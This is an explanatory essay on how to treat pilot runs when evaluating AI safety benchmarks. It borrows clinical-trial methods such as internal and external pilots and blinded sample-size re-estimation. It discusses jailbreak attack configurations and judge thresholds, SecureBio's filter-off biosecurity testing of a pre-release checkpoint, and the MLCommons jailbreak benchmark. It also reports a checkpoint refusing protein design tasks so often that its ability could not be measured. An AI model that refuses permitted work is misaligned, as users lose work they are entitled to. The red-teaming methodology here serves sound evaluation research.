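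The team can avoid this by writing down, before the pilot, the conditions under which it will count, without mentioning the score. *Does the I-CARE e-learning programme improve primary care physicians’ competence*, the protocol of a Swiss medical trial, contains such a rule. The researchers will invite 500 doctors to a pilot. They will keep the data for the main trial if the pilot doesn't lead to substantial changes in the protocol, procedures or measuring instruments. "Substantial" is open to interpretation, so a benchmark team should list the changes that would exclude the pilot data.

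### Internal and external pilots

The Swiss researchers call their design an internal pilot. Wittes and Brittain (1990), in *The role of internal pilot studies*, recommended this design for a common problem in clinical trials. To decide how many patients they need, researchers have to know how much patients' results vary, or how many people in the untreated group will fall ill. Often they can only guess. With an internal pilot, they proceed as follows:

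1. They calculate the sample size from their best guess and start the trial.
2. They estimate the uncertain figure from the first group of patients.
3. They recalculate the sample size and continue the trial with the new number.
4. At the end, they analyse all the patients together, including those from the pilot.

Wittes and Brittain simulated an example in which this procedure had a negligible effect on the false positive rate and could considerably improve the chance of detecting a real difference.

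*Internal pilot studies II*, by Zucker, Wittes and colleagues, traces the two-stage design to a 1945 proposal by Stein and compares several later versions. Gould and Shih's version uses blinded data, so whoever recalculates the sample size doesn't know which patients received the treatment.

A benchmark team could use the blinded version to compare two chatbots. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in their unsafe rates at the usual 5% significance level. If it treats the two sets of responses as independent, the number of prompts for each chatbot is about:

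n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average unsafe rate of the two chatbots and d is the difference between their rates. The team guesses that p is 10%, which gives about 565 prompts. After the first 200, the software reports a combined rate of 20%, and the team raises the number to about 1,000. Nobody knows which chatbot is ahead, so the team could not have picked the new number to favour either one.

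This protection weakens if the team can see the results for each chatbot. *Internal pilot studies I* (Wittes, Schabenberger and colleagues, 1999) calculated how the false positive rate changes when researchers use unblinded data to re-estimate how much results vary. The rate often barely changed, especially if the trial could not shrink below its original size. The change was more noticeable in some designs that allowed a smaller trial.

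Changing the sample size based on the treatment's apparent effect is riskier. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline published by the US Food and Drug Administration, warns that this can more than double the chance of a false positive if the analysis doesn't account for the change. The guideline covers only changes that researchers planned before the trial started.

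An external pilot is a separate, smaller trial run first to test whether the main trial is feasible. *Optimising error rates in programmes of pilot and definitive trials* explains that its data, unlike those from an internal pilot, are left out of the final analysis. Researchers can therefore change almost anything after an external pilot. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) gives rules for reporting randomised external pilots. The title should identify the study as a pilot or feasibility trial, and the report should include any preset criteria for going ahead with the main trial and any changes the researchers now propose to it.

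Most changes to a benchmark after a pilot resemble those that follow an external pilot.

| Change after the pilot | Closest medical design | Use of the pilot results |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the team had planned to keep the data | Internal pilot | Part of the final score |
| Number of prompts, under a written rule | Internal pilot | Part of the final score |
| Attack configuration | External pilot | Choosing the attack |
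| Judge's instructions or threshold | External pilot | Improving the judge |
| Wording of prompts or definition of a hazard | External pilot | Improving the prompts |
| Main measure | External pilot | Choosing the measure |

Medical researchers don't always keep to this division. *Impact of Remote Titration Combined With Telemonitoring* describes the internal pilot of a trial of remote heart failure care. The researchers had planned to count the clinic visits that patients needed to reach their target drug doses. After the pilot, they chose the share of patients who reached those doses as a better main measure, noting that it clearly showed the difference between the two groups.

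Factors unrelated to the treatment strongly influenced the original measure, which was a good reason to abandon it. But the patients whose results led to the new measure can't also provide an independent test of it. A benchmark team that changes its main measure after a pilot has the same problem and needs new test items.

### Four changes to a benchmark

The chatbot team might face any of the following situations.

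Suppose the software crashes after 150 of the 400 sealed prompts. Without viewing any scores, the team frees some memory, resumes at prompt 151 and finishes the run. The result can count as the final score because the repair could not have depended on how the chatbot was doing. The team should record the crash and repair as a deviation. If the repair also changes the test, for instance by shortening the chatbot's answers, the team should rerun all 400 prompts under the same conditions.

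The team must also make sure that nobody learned the results indirectly. Someone could infer them from a log of response lengths, because detailed harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals.

**The team moves the judge's threshold after viewing scores.** Suppose the judge rates each response from 0 to 10, and the protocol counts 5 or more as unsafe. The judge gives 104 responses at least a 5, so the unsafe rate is 26% and, as before, the chatbot narrowly fails. The team then reads some responses rated 5, decides they are harmless and raises the threshold to 6. The unsafe count falls to 84, or 21%, and the chatbot passes.

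The 26% remains the final score under the registered rule, even if the team is right about the responses. The team can publish the 21% next to it as an exploratory result. To make 6 the official threshold, the team needs a new run on prompts whose scores nobody has seen.

Suppose a benchmark reports the average success rate of ten attacks. After the run, the team replaces an attack that succeeded 4% of the time with one that succeeds 34% of the time, which raises the average by 3 points. The success rates of the other nine attacks are still final. The new attack's rate is a fair estimate if the team chose its settings on development prompts and didn't use the sealed responses. But the new average is provisional, because the team decided what to include in it after seeing the results. The final average is the original one, which includes the attack that was replaced.

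This verdict would change if the protocol already had a rule for replacing defective attacks and the team could show from the prompts alone that the attacks were defective.

**More prompts under a rule from before the run.** The team wants to measure the chatbot's unsafe rate with a 95% margin of error of 2 points. It plans to use between 400 and 1,500 prompts and lets the software calculate the total from the rate on the first 100, here called p₁:

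N = 1.96² × p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ 0.02²

*Blinded and unblinded sample size reestimation in crossover trials balanced for period* applies a similar rule to clinical trials, with a fixed maximum. If p₁ is 10%, the team needs 864 prompts in total, and if it is 14%, 1,156. The combined result can count as the final score. It is slightly biased because a low rate at the start leads to a smaller total, which gives the first 100 prompts more weight. If the true rate is 10%, the final rate will be about 0.1 points too low on average, which hardly matters with a margin of 2 points.

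The new total can reveal the interim result, though. Anyone who knows the formula and hears that the run needs 1,156 prompts can work out that the first 100 had an unsafe rate of 14%. The FDA guideline suggests allowing only a few possible sample sizes, so that many different results lead to the same one. The team could allow only 400, 800 or 1,500 prompts and round the formula's result up to the next allowed size.

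### A checkpoint tested before release

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, tested two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, with the service's filter for biological content switched off. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, the later checkpoint refused no questions, scored 52.0% and did better than every human expert who had taken the test.

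The score is strong evidence of what that checkpoint could do. But SecureBio doesn't say whether OpenAI released either checkpoint unchanged, so the score is provisional for the public version of GPT-5.5. The model's knowledge probably changed little before release. It is less certain that its refusals stayed the same, because developers may adjust them late. Customers also encounter filters that were off during the test.

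SecureBio found that the later checkpoint refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4, but the figure for GPT-5.4 included the effect of its filters. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about how accurately the new model would refuse such prompts in actual use.

Refusals also made it harder to measure ability. On nine protein design tasks for AI agents, the checkpoint refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining attempts. A low score wouldn't show that the model lacked the ability. In one task, every attempt contained a refusal, but the model still earned points because it often gave much of the answer anyway.

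A ranking can have the same problem. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than half the questions on a molecular biology test. It scored higher than the checkpoint on the ones it answered, but the two scores cover different questions. SecureBio also didn't systematically test whether a determined user could get around the checkpoint's refusals, so its assessment can't show that the checkpoint is safe from misuse.

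Developers differ in which versions of a model they give to outside testers. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared their practices. OpenAI had provided early checkpoints and the final candidates for GPT-5, while Britain's AI Security Institute had received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. xAI said it had released the same version it used in its final round of safety tests. If that is correct, the scores from that round apply directly to the released model.

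Confidentiality rules can also affect which checkpoint scores become public. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release results, but not results from their own tests of the released model. Published checkpoint results could therefore be more favourable than the unpublished ones.

To obtain a final score for the released model, evaluators can ask the developer to confirm that its weights and settings match the checkpoint's, or they can repeat the test after release. A test of 322 questions is easy to repeat, but with long agent tasks, evaluators may be able to repeat only a sample. If a model passes about half of 100 tasks both before and after release, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, assuming independent results, so evaluators could miss a modest change.

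### The status of MLCommons v1.0

Maple and colleagues call version 1.0 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark a "design study", meaning a first run that estimates how much each part of the benchmark contributes to the variation in the results. They plan to use these estimates to decide how many prompts, models and human labels the next version needs. Version 1.0 also looks like a final evaluation, because MLCommons published grades for eight named models.

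The five questions give a mixed result:

| Question | Answer for version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Did choices depend on the results? | Partly: the team dropped an attack that the judge couldn't assess, and kept Qwen after collecting the responses |
| Were items and systems separate from tuning? | The prompts were, but Qwen was not |
| Did the team set the stopping point beforehand? | Apparently, since the design specifies 264 seed prompts |
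| Did the run finish? | No: it covers eight of ten planned models and eleven of twelve attacks |
| Are these the released systems? | Yes, though a company may add filters when it uses one of them |

The grades are therefore provisional. Maple and colleagues consider the judge stable enough for relative grades but acknowledge that its errors may differ between models. The grades can help a company decide which models to examine more closely, but a difference of one grade is a weak reason to choose one model over another.

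Version 1.0 most resembles an external pilot. For version 1.1, MLCommons plans a new judge, a larger set of human labels, and seed prompts from its private official set. These changes affect what the benchmark measures, so the team can't pool the results of the two versions. Eldridge and colleagues recommend that medical researchers put "pilot" or "feasibility" in the title of an external pilot. The MLCommons title has only a version number, and many readers will take "1.0" to mean a finished product.

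As Maple and colleagues warn, readers also can't treat the fall in the average resilience gap, from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0, as direct evidence of safer models, because the mix of models alone could explain it. With only the three smaller models, whose average gap was about 21 points, the benchmark would have appeared to show a slight decline in safety. To measure a real change, MLCommons would have to run the same version on old and new models.

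### When runs are expensive

Setting development results aside can seem wasteful, especially with AI agents. If each attempt at a long task costs $20, a team that tests six configurations on 100 tasks spends $12,000 on results that don't count towards the final score. Any verified failures still show that the system can fail, but the team may reasonably want to use more of the data.

With planned reuse, the team runs an internal pilot and keeps its results. The attack and the judge must be ready before the pilot starts, because the team can't repair them afterwards and keep the data. The FDA guideline similarly says that an adaptive trial generally shouldn't replace earlier trials that explore a range of doses. Planned reuse also requires the team to run the tasks in stages, because if all of them run in parallel, the results arrive too late to change the sample size.

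Including the winning configuration's development results in the final score can bias the score upward while barely improving its accuracy. Suppose six configurations each have a true success rate of 30%, and their errors are independent. A team tests each on 100 tasks, picks the one with the highest observed rate and runs it on another 300. If the team reports only the new tasks, the standard error is 2.65 points. If it combines all 400, the reported rate is about 1.5 points too high on average, and the typical error from bias and chance together is 2.57 points. Statisticians have developed corrections for some designs of this kind, but the team would have to plan for one in advance.

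Sample splitting is simpler, and the chatbot team used it when it set aside 100 of its 500 prompts for development. With 500 tasks and a success rate of 26%, the standard error would be 2.0 points if the team used every task for the score, 2.2 points if it reserved 100 for development, and 2.8 points if it reserved half. A small development set therefore makes the final score only slightly less precise, but the team is more likely to pick a mediocre attack than with a larger one.

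A team that can't spare any tasks for a separate test set can split its tasks into two halves. It tunes one attack on the first half and tests it on the second, then tunes another on the second half and tests it on the first, and averages the two results. Every task contributes to the score, and the team never tests an attack on the tasks used to tune it. But the tuning takes more work, and the two halves may produce different attacks, so the average measures the team's method of finding attacks rather than any single attack. The team also needs to tune with software that starts afresh for each half, because people would remember the responses from the first half while tuning on the second.
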